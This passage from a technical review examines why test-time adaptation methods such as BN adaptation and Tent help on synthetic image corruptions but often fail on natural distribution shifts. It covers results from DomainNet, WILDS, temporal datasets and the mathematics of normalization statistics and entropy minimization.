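The offline methods' gains could come from using more data or from changing more of the network. Extra passes over the data are not enough on their own. After ten passes over DomainNet, Tent had gained less than BN adaptation alone, and EATA's gain had risen only from 4.2 to 4.4 points, while CoTTA's had risen from 4.3 to 9.6. Tent and EATA adjust only the scale and shift of the normalization layers, whereas CoTTA, NRC and AdaContrast update all of the network's weights. This suggests that natural shifts often require new features, which rescaling the old ones cannot supply. Updating every weight does not guarantee a large gain, though, since CoTTA gained only 1.5 points on Office-Home after ten passes.

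Methods that work well on natural shifts can also do poorly on corruptions. AdaContrast gained 3.2 points more on DomainNet than on ImageNet-C, where BN adaptation, which requires no training, beat it. But AdaContrast had the best result on CIFAR-10-C, so its weakness on ImageNet-C seems to come from that dataset's low starting accuracy or its 1,000 classes rather than from corruptions in general.

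### Six styles from DomainNet

On ImageNet-D, the part of DomainNet that ImageNet models can be tested on, the gain depends heavily on image style. Rusak and colleagues adapted their ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-L2 to each style separately, again with the settings from ImageNet-C's extra corruptions. The table shows top-1 error in percent.

| Style | ResNet-50 | With BN adaptation | With robust pseudo-labeling | EfficientNet-L2 | With robust pseudo-labeling |
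|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 40.1 | 41.1 | 37.3 | 29.2 | 27.9 |
| Paintings | 65.1 | 63.5 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 40.9 |
| Clip art | 76.0 | 70.2 | 63.6 | 45.0 | 37.9 |
| Sketches | 82.0 | 78.3 | 73.0 | 56.4 | 51.5 |
| Infographics | 89.6 | 88.2 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 94.3 |
| Quick drawings | 99.2 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |

The gains are largest on domains of intermediate difficulty. With the ResNet-50, pseudo-labeling gained 12.4 points on clip art and 9.0 on sketches, but only 2.8 on real photographs, where BN adaptation raised the error. On quick drawings, the network classifies fewer than 1% of images correctly, which leaves almost no correct predictions to learn from. Rusak and colleagues attribute the failures on infographics and quick drawings to poor pseudo-labels.

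Starting error does not fully explain those failures, though. EfficientNet-L2 began with a lower error on infographics than the ResNet-50, but it got 16.4 points worse while the ResNet-50 improved by 4.5.

The gain from adaptation also depends on the kind of error the model makes. An unadapted ResNet-50 often labels clip art and paintings "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope", all of which are ImageNet classes. It is classifying the picture's style instead of the object in it, and adaptation can reinforce this error.

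### Hospital slides and satellite images

*WILDS* (2020), which introduced the WILDS datasets, describes many of them as suitable for test-time adaptation. It gives the example of a wildlife model that should work at any new camera, since training a separate model for each would be impractical. Rusak and colleagues tested three of the datasets in full, choosing settings on WILDS's separate validation sets.

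Camelyon17 produced one of the largest gains on any natural shift. The model must decide whether the center of a tissue image contains tumor, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. BN adaptation raised a DenseNet-121's accuracy from 63.1% to 88.0%, and entropy minimization raised it to 91.6%, a gain of 28.5 points over the unadapted model.

Some of that gain probably has little to do with the new hospital, because BN adaptation also raised accuracy from 81.4% to 97.8% on new images from the original distribution. The stored statistics must have been a poor fit from the start. At the other hospital, used for validation, entropy minimization gained only 4.0 points.

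The shift on Camelyon17 also resembles a corruption in that hospitals stain tissue differently, which changes the colors of the images. According to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), randomly varying the colors of the training images, along with other alterations, raised a model's accuracy at the new hospital from 70.8% to 82.0% without any adaptation.

Rusak and colleagues found no such gain on four other WILDS datasets. On RxRx1, where the model identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, each of the three methods lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 29.4%. On FMoW, where the model identifies the use of a building or piece of land in a satellite image, BN adaptation lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 51.8%, and entropy minimization lowered it to 52.2%. Their first runs on wildlife photographs (iWildCam) and on a dataset for mapping poverty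 from satellite images also showed no improvement.

Rusak and colleagues suggest that the reason is mixing within the test sets. The Camelyon17 test images all come from one hospital, whereas the RxRx1 test set mixes many laboratory runs and the FMoW test set mixes several world regions. If half of a batch is bright desert and half is dark forest, the batch mean matches neither, and normalizing with it may be worse than using the stored mean. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by separating the regions and adapting to each.

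In a later experiment, Schirmer and colleagues reduced the mixing by using FMoW-Time, a version of the same data in which images arrive in order of year. They trained the network on images from 2002–2012 and adapted it to images from 2013–2017. When the classes were evenly mixed, none of the eight methods they tested beat the source model's 68.9% accuracy. BN adaptation lost 1.3 points and T3A lost 2.2. Mixed years therefore cannot be the only obstacle, although images from different regions may still have arrived together.

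Unlabeled data can improve accuracy on FMoW's satellite images in settings other than test-time adaptation. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* gave its methods unlabeled images and also the labeled training data, which test-time adaptation does not allow. Most of the methods still failed to beat ordinary training across WILDS, but Noisy Student and SwAV, which pretrains on unlabeled images, consistently raised accuracy on the new domains in both FMoW and Camelyon17. On FMoW, as on DomainNet, unlabeled images may therefore still be useful even when BN adaptation or entropy minimization fails.

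### Shifts over decades

Schirmer and colleagues ran the same methods on two other datasets that change over time. Yearbook contains portraits of American high school students, and the model predicts each student's gender. It trains on portraits from 1930 to 1969 and is tested on portraits from 1970 to 2013. EVIS contains Google search images of ten kinds of electronic products and vehicles, with training images from 2009–2011 and test images from 2012–2020.

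Accuracy on Yearbook rose from 81.3% to 84.5% with BN adaptation, and Tent gave an almost identical result. STAD reached 85.5%. The gains are uncertain because they are about as large as the standard deviation of the source model's accuracy over three training runs, which was 4.2 points.

On EVIS, BN adaptation lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 45.7%, and the other four methods that adapt the body of the network reached at most 46.1%. T3A gained 1.0 point. The shift in EVIS comes from product redesigns, and recomputing normalization statistics on a batch of images does not train a network to recognize newer phones.

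Unlike T3A, STAD assumes that class prototypes drift gradually, so it estimates each new set from the previous set and the features of the latest batch. Removing that link between periods cut its accuracy on Yearbook from 85.5% to 61.0%. STAD was the most consistent method across the three temporal datasets, but with evenly mixed classes it gained only 0.1 point on EVIS and lost 0.1 on FMoW-Time. Its larger gains came when the images arrived sorted by class.

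### Vision-language models and facial expressions

Work since 2025 has extended these tests to large pretrained models, and the gap remains. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) benchmarks adaptation methods on vision-language models such as CLIP, which match images to text. It reports that newer methods gain little over the earliest ones, and that adaptation made the models less trustworthy even where it raised their accuracy.

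*Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on three collections of face photographs labeled with seven emotions. The collections differ in where the photographs came from, who is in them and how people labeled them. The model was ViT-L/16, a transformer with 303 million parameters. It uses layer normalization, so it had no stored batch statistics to replace. Tent and SAR adjusted its layer-normalization parameters instead.

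SHOT produced the study's headline gain, 11.3 points, when a model trained on FERPlus (small grayscale faces) classified images from AffectNet (gathered from search engines). With SHOT, the same model lost 13.9 points on the third collection, RAF-DB. Averaged over the six pairs of different training and test collections, SHOT lost 2.0 points, Tent gained 0.2 and T3A gained 1.8. T3A's largest gain was 7.5 points, from AffectNet to FERPlus, the pair the researchers measured as least similar. CoTTA gained on none of the pairs.

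Turnbull and colleagues attribute SHOT's gains to label noise, since AffectNet's annotators agreed with each other on only 60.7% of a sample of images. They recommend SHOT for noisy test sets and entropy minimization for clean ones. The results for Tent, which minimizes entropy, fit this recommendation fairly well. Tent gained 2.7 points when adapting from AffectNet to the cleaner RAF-DB and lost 2.1 points when adapting from FERPlus to AffectNet.

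SHOT's results without any shift suggest another possible cause. When models were tested on the collection they had trained on, SHOT lost 23.2 points on RAF-DB and 17.5 on FERPlus, but only 2.6 on AffectNet. Its results therefore depended on the test collection whether or not there was a shift. SHOT pushes predictions toward an even spread over the classes, which would do the most damage where some emotions are much more common than others. The experiments do not separate that effect from label noise.

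## Matching normalization statistics and the low-level shift hypothesis

BN adaptation accounts for most of the difference in gains between corruptions and natural shifts, so an explanation of the gap has to begin with what a new mean and variance can repair. Suppose a shift turns every activation *x* in a channel into *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive. A channel that had mean μ and standard deviation σ now has mean *a*μ + *b* and standard deviation *a*σ. Normalizing a shifted activation with these new values gives

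$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Both *a* and *b* drop out, and the layer outputs what it would have output for the clean image.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on clean images, and a shift with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 3 changes these to 3.5 and 1. An activation of 5 normalizes to (5 − 1)/2 = 2 on clean images. The shift turns it into 5.5, which normalizes to (5.5 − 3.5)/1 = 2 with the new statistics and (5.5 − 1)/2 = 2.25 with the stored ones. The stored statistics cause a larger error for an activation of −1, which normalizes to −1 on clean images. The shift turns it into 2.5, which they normalize to 0.75. In a ResNet, the next operation sets negative numbers to zero and passes positive ones on, so (leaving γ and β aside) the following layer receives 0.75 when it should receive 0.

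The cancellation is exact only if *a* and *b* are the same for every image and position within a channel, because the layer computes one mean and variance per channel. They may differ between channels. Adding a constant to every pixel meets this condition at the first layer, as long as no pixel hits its maximum, because a filter's output is a weighted sum of pixels and so shifts by the same amount everywhere. The scale *a* must also be nonzero. If a filter that responds to fur outputs the same number for a sketched bear as for a sketched snake, rescaling cannot recover the difference.

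New statistics only partly correct the effect of random noise. Suppose noise adds a random number with a standard deviation of 1.5 to each activation in the same channel. Variances add, so the channel's standard deviation grows from 2 to 2.5. New statistics bring the total spread back to normal, but part of that spread is now noise, and an activation that was 5 before the noise normalizes to 1.6 on average instead of 2.

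### Burns and Steinhardt's argument

*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the *ax* + *b* equation to explain why BN adaptation helps on some shifts but not others. The argument has three premises.

One reason matching normalization statistics can help is that many shifts change a channel's mean and scale in about the same way for all images. If every image becomes greener, and green went with frogs in the training data, then only a very green image is still evidence of a frog. Subtracting the new, higher mean corrects for this. If every image becomes blurrier, a filter that detects edges responds more weakly everywhere, and dividing by the new, smaller standard deviation amplifies what remains.

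Another premise is that the hidden layers of ImageNet classifiers mostly encode texture and style, so changes in these are the ones that new statistics can correct. Burns and Steinhardt relied here on a 2019 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, which argued that such classifiers depend too much on texture. They also cited earlier work on style transfer (redrawing one picture in the style of another), which had found that matching batch-normalization statistics between two images is an effective method. On this view, BN adaptation maps the style of the test images back to the style of the training images.

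The hypothesis also assumes that natural shifts often don't change local image statistics. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs from the same kind of source as ImageNet, and Burns and Steinhardt see no reason for its textures to differ much. More abstract changes may not affect the activations at all, because the network was never trained to detect them.

Together, the premises lead to the low-level shift hypothesis that BN adaptation gains most when a shift changes noise, contrast, color or texture, and little when it changes what the images depict. Under this hypothesis, whether the shift is synthetic or natural does not matter in itself.

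Burns and Steinhardt tested a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet sets and a smaller network (WideResNet) on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They computed the new statistics from the whole unlabeled test set, separately for each corruption and severity. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Source model | BN adaptation | BN adaptation with training augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
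| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet, clean | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet, clean | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 |

BN adaptation gained 8.8 points on ImageNet-C and lost 2.3 on ImageNet-V2, as the hypothesis predicts. Similarly, calibration error fell from 12.0 to 5.2 on ImageNet-C but only from 10.6 to 10.3 on ImageNet-V2.

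Stylized ImageNet supports the hypothesis less well than Burns and Steinhardt suggest. It repaints ImageNet's images in many textures and styles but leaves the objects in place, so if the hypothesis is right, BN adaptation should do best there. Burns and Steinhardt count it as a success because accuracy rose by 43% of its starting value, compared with 23% on ImageNet-C. But accuracy started at only 7.1%. The network had lost 69 points relative to clean ImageNet, and BN adaptation recovered 3.1 of them, or about 4%. It recovered 23% of the loss on ImageNet-C and 50% on CIFAR-10-C. The most likely reason for the small recovery on Stylized ImageNet is that the styles vary from image to image, so no single *a* and *b* fits them all, but Burns and Steinhardt did not test this by adapting to each style separately.

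New normalization statistics recovered 11.5 of the roughly 37 points of accuracy that a ResNet-50 lost on ImageNet-C, less than a third. Schneider and colleagues, who reported this result, nevertheless concluded that differences in mean and variance account for most of the damage that corruptions do. The remaining loss may come from information that the corruption destroyed, or from changes that a mean and a variance per channel do not capture.

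### Shifts that are not the same everywhere

BN adaptation lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by 2 points, even though there is no shift to correct. Burns and Steinhardt traced the loss to training augmentation, which pads each image with black pixels and then crops it at random, so many training images have a black strip along an edge. In one first-layer filter, these strips produce a spike of activations that is absent for uncropped images. The channel's mean on test images is therefore lower than the stored mean, and BN adaptation raises all of the channel's activations, including those that were already right.

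A small calculation of theirs shows how this can turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a classifier predicts one class for negative inputs and another for positive ones, and that half of the negative class's inputs lie around −9 and half around −1, giving a mean of −5 and a variance of 17. If the mixture changes to three quarters around −9 and one quarter around −1, every input is still on the correct side of zero, but the mean falls to −7 and the variance to 13. Restoring the old mean and variance then moves the group at −1 to about +1.9, where the classifier predicts the wrong class.

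The remedy is to compute the statistics on test images with the training augmentation applied, and then predict on the unaugmented images. It removed the whole loss on clean CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-V2 it raised accuracy from 60.9% to 63.8%, slightly above the source model's 63.2%. (Burns and Steinhardt's text attributes the 63.2% to plain BN adaptation, but their table shows that it is the source model's accuracy.) Some of the losses reported on re-collected photographs may therefore come from how researchers estimate the statistics rather than from the photographs themselves. However, the remedy lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by 3.6 points.

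A shift can also differ between parts of an image. Burns and Steinhardt replaced the outer pixels of every CIFAR-10 image with black, leaving the central quarter of the area. BN adaptation cut the source model's accuracy on these images from 65.0% to 52.5%, and on TinyImageNet from 22.6% to 11.8%. The black border lowers the mean of the whole channel, and normalizing with that mean rescales the unchanged center.

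They illustrate this with a channel that has two positions. The first carries the class signal, with values around 2 for one class and 6 for the other, and the classifier's boundary is at 4. The second averages 4 and carries no signal, so the channel's mean is 4. Blacking out the second position lowers the channel's mean to 2. BN adaptation then moves the value 2 to where the old mean was, which is on the boundary, so the classifier gets half of the class with values around 2 wrong.

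The black border is a programmed filter, identical for every image, yet BN adaptation lowers accuracy on it. This is good evidence that being synthetic is not what makes a shift repairable by BN adaptation. ImageNet-C's corruptions suit the method because they affect all images and most positions alike, and because experimenters usually present one corruption at a time.

Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C's corruptions and severities into one test set. BN adaptation lowered a ResNet-50's error on this set from 61.1% to 60.9%, whereas adapting to each corruption separately had lowered it by 11.5 points. The images and filters were the same in both cases, so the mixing alone explains the smaller gain. A ResNet-50 with group normalization did better on the shuffled set than the adapted network, with an error of 57.3%.

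Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, confirmed the effect and partly corrected it. They found that accuracy falls by about 15% on average when several corruptions arrive together, and that activations in the normalization layers form a separate cluster for each corruption, with different means and variances. Their method groups the images in a batch by how similar their channel means are, regroups them at each layer, and normalizes each group with a blend of its own statistics and the stored ones. They report a 30% improvement in accuracy over earlier methods on mixed streams.

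Natural test sets are often mixed in this way. ImageNet-R puts cartoons, embroidery and tattoos into one set, and Schneider and colleagues attribute the small gain on ObjectNet to a shift that is not systematic across images. But mixing cannot explain all of the gap, because gains were also small, and most errors remained, on ImageNet-Sketch, which has a single style, and on the DomainNet paintings and sketches, which Rusak and colleagues adapted to separately.

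### Do hidden layers mostly encode texture?

Geirhos and colleagues based their claim about texture on pictures whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another. ImageNet networks tended to classify these pictures by texture, while people tended to use shape. This finding is about decisions, but Burns and Steinhardt need a claim about what the hidden layers contain, and a network could encode shape while making little use of it. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) measures how much shape information a network represents separately from how much that information contributes to its decisions.

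The more recent *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the finding about decisions as well. It argues that pictures with conflicting cues force an artificial choice, and instead measures how much accuracy people and networks lose when shape, texture or color is suppressed in turn. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and newer designs and training recipes reduced that reliance considerably.

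This weakens the premise as Burns and Steinhardt worded it, but the hypothesis can survive in a modified form. It requires that networks depend on local detail, which includes local shape as well as texture. Noise and blur damage small pieces of outline as much as texture, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation helps in exactly the case of a filter that detects edges. However, a sketch keeps many outlines and discards texture, so a network that relied only on local shape should cope with sketches better than ResNet-50s do.

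Burgert and colleagues also found that models for medical images depended most on color and models for satellite images on texture. The medical result fits the large gain on Camelyon17, where hospitals stain tissue in different colors. But BN adaptation lowered accuracy on FMoW, a satellite dataset, so for adaptation to help, a model must rely on low-level features and the shift must also be in those features.

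In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, which proposed AdaBN, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to mark clouds in images from one satellite and tested it on images from two others, whose sensors produced different colors, textures and ranges of values. BN adaptation raised the overlap between the predicted and true cloud areas (mean intersection over union) from 38.95% to 64.50% on one satellite and from 14.54% to 29.66% on the other. These are natural shifts in the ordinary sense, since nobody applied a filter to the images, yet the gains are as large as any on corruption benchmarks. In FMoW, by contrast, the test images come from later years, and the buildings themselves may look different.

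The results on PACS also support the low-level shift hypothesis, because its domains differ visibly in color and texture, and BN adaptation removes about as large a share of the errors there as on corrupted images. But BN adaptation does not help on Office-Home, which also mixes art, clip art and photographs, so differences in style alone do not seem to determine how much BN adaptation gains.

### How far natural shifts move the statistics

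Yu and colleagues suspected that natural shifts barely change the normalization statistics, but they did not measure this. If it were true in general, BN adaptation would do almost no harm on natural shifts, because it would replace the statistics with nearly the same values.

ImageNet-V2 seems to have no systematic shift that correct normalization statistics could remove. Schneider and colleagues reached this conclusion by computing new statistics from batches of increasing size. Small batches gave poor estimates and high error, and as the batches grew, the error settled at the level of the unadapted network.

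In 2016, Li and colleagues had directly measured other natural shifts and got a different result. They took photographs of the same classes from Caltech-256 and Bing image searches, ran them in batches of 64 through a network trained on ImageNet, and recorded the mean and variance of every channel in one layer for each batch. Using these statistics alone, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from. The batches separated in both shallow and deep layers. So the statistics do change consistently between these two ordinary photograph collections.

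Replacing the normalization statistics hardly helped when the network was trained on Caltech-256 and tested on Bing images, with accuracy rising only from 35.1% to 35.2%. In the other direction, it rose from 64.6% to 68.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that the Bing images are too diverse and noisy to adapt to, which is again the problem of a shift that differs from image to image.

They also measured distances on Office, a dataset of 31 object classes with images from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. They used the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as their means and variances move apart. The table gives the divergence averaged over channels and the same network's accuracy.

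| Shift | Shallow layer, before and after | Deep layer, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to webcam | 0.072 → 0.023 | 0.061 → 0.013 | 70.3 → 74.2 |
| Amazon to SLR | 0.231 → 0.027 | 0.050 → 0.014 | 70.5 → 73.1 |

On two pairs of domains, BN adaptation removed between two thirds and nine tenths of the measured distance and gained 3.9 and 2.6 points. The pair with the larger distance in the shallow layer gained less. Two pairs cannot establish a rule, but they show that aligning the statistics of a natural shift is easy and that most of the errors remain after alignment. The average gain over all six pairs was only 1.2 points.

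On ImageNet-C the distance is more informative. Schneider and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which for a single channel, before they normalize it, is

$$W = \sqrt{(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2 + (\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2}$$

where the subscript *s* stands for the training images and *t* for the test images. In the worked example at the start, with means of 1 and 3.5 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, it comes to about 2.7. Averaged over the layers of a ResNet-50, the distance rose and fell with the error on ImageNet-C. A straight line fitted to one corruption predicted the accuracy on that corruption to within one or two points. A line fitted to a different corruption of the same family, such as another blur, missed by about 5 to 15 points. The distance also tracked the error that remained after BN adaptation, so a corruption that moves the statistics far tends to do other damage too.

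Li and colleagues used a different distance on a different network, so their numbers do not show whether Office changes the statistics less than ImageNet-C does. They are enough to reject the general claim that natural shifts leave the statistics unchanged. A better account is that both kinds of shift change the statistics, but correcting them restores the right answers only if the network's features still carry the class information. For Schneider and colleagues, the gain on ImageNet-C suggests that the features remain useful under corruption and are only at the wrong scale, whereas on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet the learned features are themselves the problem. Schirmer and colleagues draw a similar distinction for shifts over time, which they think often change the structure of what the images show, while corruptions mostly remove information from a scene that stays the same.

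### Which layers a shift affects

If corruptions are low-level changes and many natural shifts are not, adapting to each should require changing different parts of a network. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. Using a small number of labeled images from each new setting, they trained one block of layers at a time and froze the rest.

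On corrupted images, training only the first block worked best. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised accuracy from 52.6% to 82.8%, while training every layer reached 79.9%. Training a middle block worked best when the classes stayed the same but their members changed, for instance when the test images showed different vegetables from the training images. Training the last layer worked best when the link between features and labels changed, as in a version of CIFAR-10 with its labels reversed.

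Two natural shifts from WILDS gave opposite results. Lee and colleagues tested CLIP's ViT-B/16 on images from a new hospital and on new satellite images, and reported accuracy in percent.

| Layers trained | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding layer (the first) | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

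Training the first layer worked best for Camelyon17, as it does for corruptions, and training late layers worked best for FMoW. Lee and colleagues attribute the Camelyon17 shift to lighting, which differs between hospitals, and the FMoW shift to the shape and spacing of buildings. BN adaptation fits this pattern, gaining about 25 points on Camelyon17 and losing about one on FMoW. This agreement suggests that the difference comes from the shifts themselves rather than from one method, especially since the layer-training experiments used labels and a network without batch normalization.

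They also prove a simple version of the result for a two-layer network and a shift that multiplies each input by an invertible matrix, as brightening and Gaussian blur roughly do. Adapting the first layer can undo this shift completely by applying the inverse matrix. Changing only the last layer may not be enough, because the unadapted first layer can discard directions in the input that the answer depends on. BN adaptation is much weaker than retraining the first layer, since it can rescale and shift each channel but cannot mix channels.

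The pattern also appeared without labels, at least for corruptions. Lee and colleagues ran MEMO online and compared updating different sets of layers. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 75.5% when MEMO updated only the first two layers and to 69.7% when it updated all of them, but it did not rise when MEMO updated only the last. On ImageNet-C, updating only the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, while updating every layer reduced it to 1.8%. They did not run this test on natural shifts, where the results would have been most relevant to the gap.

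Other measurements fit the low-level shift hypothesis less well. Schneider and colleagues found that ImageNet-C changes the statistics most in the early and late layers of a ResNet-50 that reduce the image's resolution, and Li and colleagues saw changes at both depths on natural shifts. The late changes might only be early ones carried forward through the network, but neither group separated these from changes that arise in the late layers. *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (2024) found that the best layers to adapt depend on both the shift and the loss that the method minimizes.

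Channels differ as well as layers. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, gave each channel its own weight α between the stored and the new statistics:

$$\tilde{\mu} = \alpha\mu_t + (1-\alpha)\mu_s$$

Lim and colleagues set α before deployment by comparing how the network's gradients respond to clean training images and to altered copies, which requires labeled training data. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, with batches of 200, the source model's error was 18.3%. Replacing all the statistics lowered it to 14.5%, and their blend lowered it to 11.7%. Complete replacement therefore did worse than blending even on corruptions, where replacement works best. Blending is now common, and the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes a version that updates the stored values with a running average of the test batches.

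*Adapting Without Gradients* (Khazem and Mohamed Serouis, 2026) tested the *ax* + *b* idea on the features that a frozen network passes to its last layer. It described each class by the mean and covariance of its training features. From each test batch, it estimated one matrix and one offset that map the training features to the test features, then applied this map to every class description. Because all classes share the same map, it can help only if the shift is roughly the same for every class.

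On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over two ResNets with batch normalization, the class descriptions without the map gave 71.8% accuracy, about the same as the unadapted network. The map raised this to 85.7%, the same as Tent, while T3A, which moves class prototypes one at a time, reached only 66.5%. This suggests that at the last layer the effect of a CIFAR-10 corruption still looks much like one affine change shared by all classes. Most of what Tent recovers on CIFAR-10-C was therefore still present at the last layer, which qualifies the idea that late adjustments fail on corruptions because early layers have already lost the information.

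The result on ImageNet-C was the opposite, a loss of 21.2 points against the unadapted network. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis attribute the loss to batches of 64 images for 1,000 classes, which leave out most classes, so a change in which classes are present looks like a shift. But the class descriptions had already lost 19.0 points before any map moved them, so this result is a poor test of whether the corruptions are affine at that depth.

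## What entropy minimization does to a shifted model

Unlike BN adaptation, which rescales activations using newly measured statistics, entropy minimization uses the model's predictions to update parameters learned in training. On ImageNet-C, it adds almost as much accuracy as BN adaptation does. But it uses no information about which predictions are right, so its effect depends on what the shifted model already gets right.

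### Tent step by step

Wang and colleagues begin by collecting the scale γ and the shift β of every channel in every normalization layer, which together make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The rest of the network stays frozen, and Tent discards the means and variances stored during training. It then repeats five steps for each batch of test images:

1. Pass the batch through the network. Each normalization layer computes the batch's own mean and variance, normalizes with them, and applies the current γ and β.
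2. Output a prediction for each image.
3. Compute the entropy of each image's probabilities and average it over the batch.
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to every γ and β, which gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest.
5. Move every γ and β a small step in the opposite direction and keep the new values for the next batch.

Minimizing entropy on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the class the model already ranks first. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by optimizing parameters shared by all the images in a batch. To check that the update generalized beyond the images that produced it, they adapted on images other than the test images, with the same shift. With equal numbers of images, the error changed by less than 0.1 points.

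"Tent: Fully Test-Time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization" gives two reasons for minimizing entropy. On CIFAR-100-C, confident predictions were more often right, and heavier corruption raised entropy and loss together. The evidence that lowering entropy lowers the loss is weaker. Adaptation lowered both for most of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22 (1 would be perfect agreement).

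### Why labels flip

With two classes, a model can output a single number *z* (the logit) and predict the positive class when *z* is above zero. The probability of the positive class is *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), and the entropy is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). Its derivative with respect to *p* is log((1 − *p*)/*p*), which equals −*z*, and the derivative of *p* with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying them gives

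$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

A step that lowers entropy moves against this gradient, which adds a positive multiple of *z* to *z*. Positive logits therefore rise and negative ones fall, whatever the true label is. The change is largest at logits of about 1.5 and −1.5, where the model is about 82% sure, and it is small when the model is nearly certain or nearly undecided.

If every image had its own adjustable logit, a small step would never change a prediction. Predictions flip because the images share parameters. The simplest shared parameter is a single bias added to every image's logit. For example, a model could take a step of size 0.6 on the summed entropy of four images with logits 2, 2, 1 and −0.3.

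| Logit | *p*(1 − *p*) | Pull on the bias, *z p*(1 − *p*) | Logit after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 1.33 |
| −0.3 | 0.244 | −0.073 | 0.03 |

The pulls add up to about 0.54, and multiplying by 0.6 adds about 0.33 to the bias. The last image pulls the other way, but the other three outweigh it, so its prediction flips to positive. This step raises accuracy from 75% to 100% if all four images are positive, but lowers it from 25% to 0% if all four are negative. The entropy falls by the same amount in both cases, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart.

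With more than two classes, the step changes the logit of class *k* in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

which is positive when *p*<sub>k</sub> is larger than e<sup>−H</sup>. For probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 the threshold is about 0.337, so the first class gains and the other two lose. *CAMA* (2026), a paper on adapting vision-language models, proves that a step of this kind on an image's logits keeps the top class on top and widens its lead over every other class.

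*CAMA* also proves what follows when every image in a batch has the same top class. The entropy of a prediction is never less than −log of its largest probability, so the largest probability is at least e<sup>−H</sup>. Averaging over the batch gives

$$\bar{p}_{k^*} \ge e^{-L}$$

where *L* is the batch's average entropy and the left side is the average probability of the shared top class. After the step in the example, all four images lean positive. Their average entropy is 0.45, so the average probability of the positive class must be at least 0.64, and it is in fact 0.78. If further steps lower the entropy to 0.1, that probability must be at least 0.90. The shared parameters that Wang and colleagues rely on to prevent the trivial solution therefore give no protection when the whole batch agrees. Streams that show many images of one class in a row make such agreement common.

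Wang and colleagues found that Tent can lower or raise error on digit recognition. They trained a network on SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and adapted it to MNIST (handwritten digits). The error was 18.2% without adaptation, 15.7% with BN adaptation, and 10.0% after one pass of Tent, falling to 8.2% after ten. In the other direction, from MNIST to SVHN, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. But Tent can still help when the starting error is high, as it does for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, where the unadapted error is even higher and Tent lowers it a great deal.

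### How much comes from the statistics and how much from entropy

The entropy steps account for the difference between Tent's gain and the gain from BN adaptation. The table shows this difference, using the accuracies (in percent) that Yu and colleagues measured in 2023 at severity 5.

| Test set | Source model | BN adaptation | Tent | Gain from statistics | Further gain from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
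| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 22.6 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.6 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 31.7 | 43.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |

Entropy minimization accounts for nearly half of the gain on ImageNet-C but only 3% of it on CIFAR-10-C. The CIFAR-10-C figure depends on the settings. Zhao and colleagues tuned Tent with the test labels and found a further gain of 5.8 points. The effect can also be large on some corruptions even when the average is small. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three methods on CIFAR-10-C and reports that Tent's advantage is clearest on the noisiest and most severe conditions.

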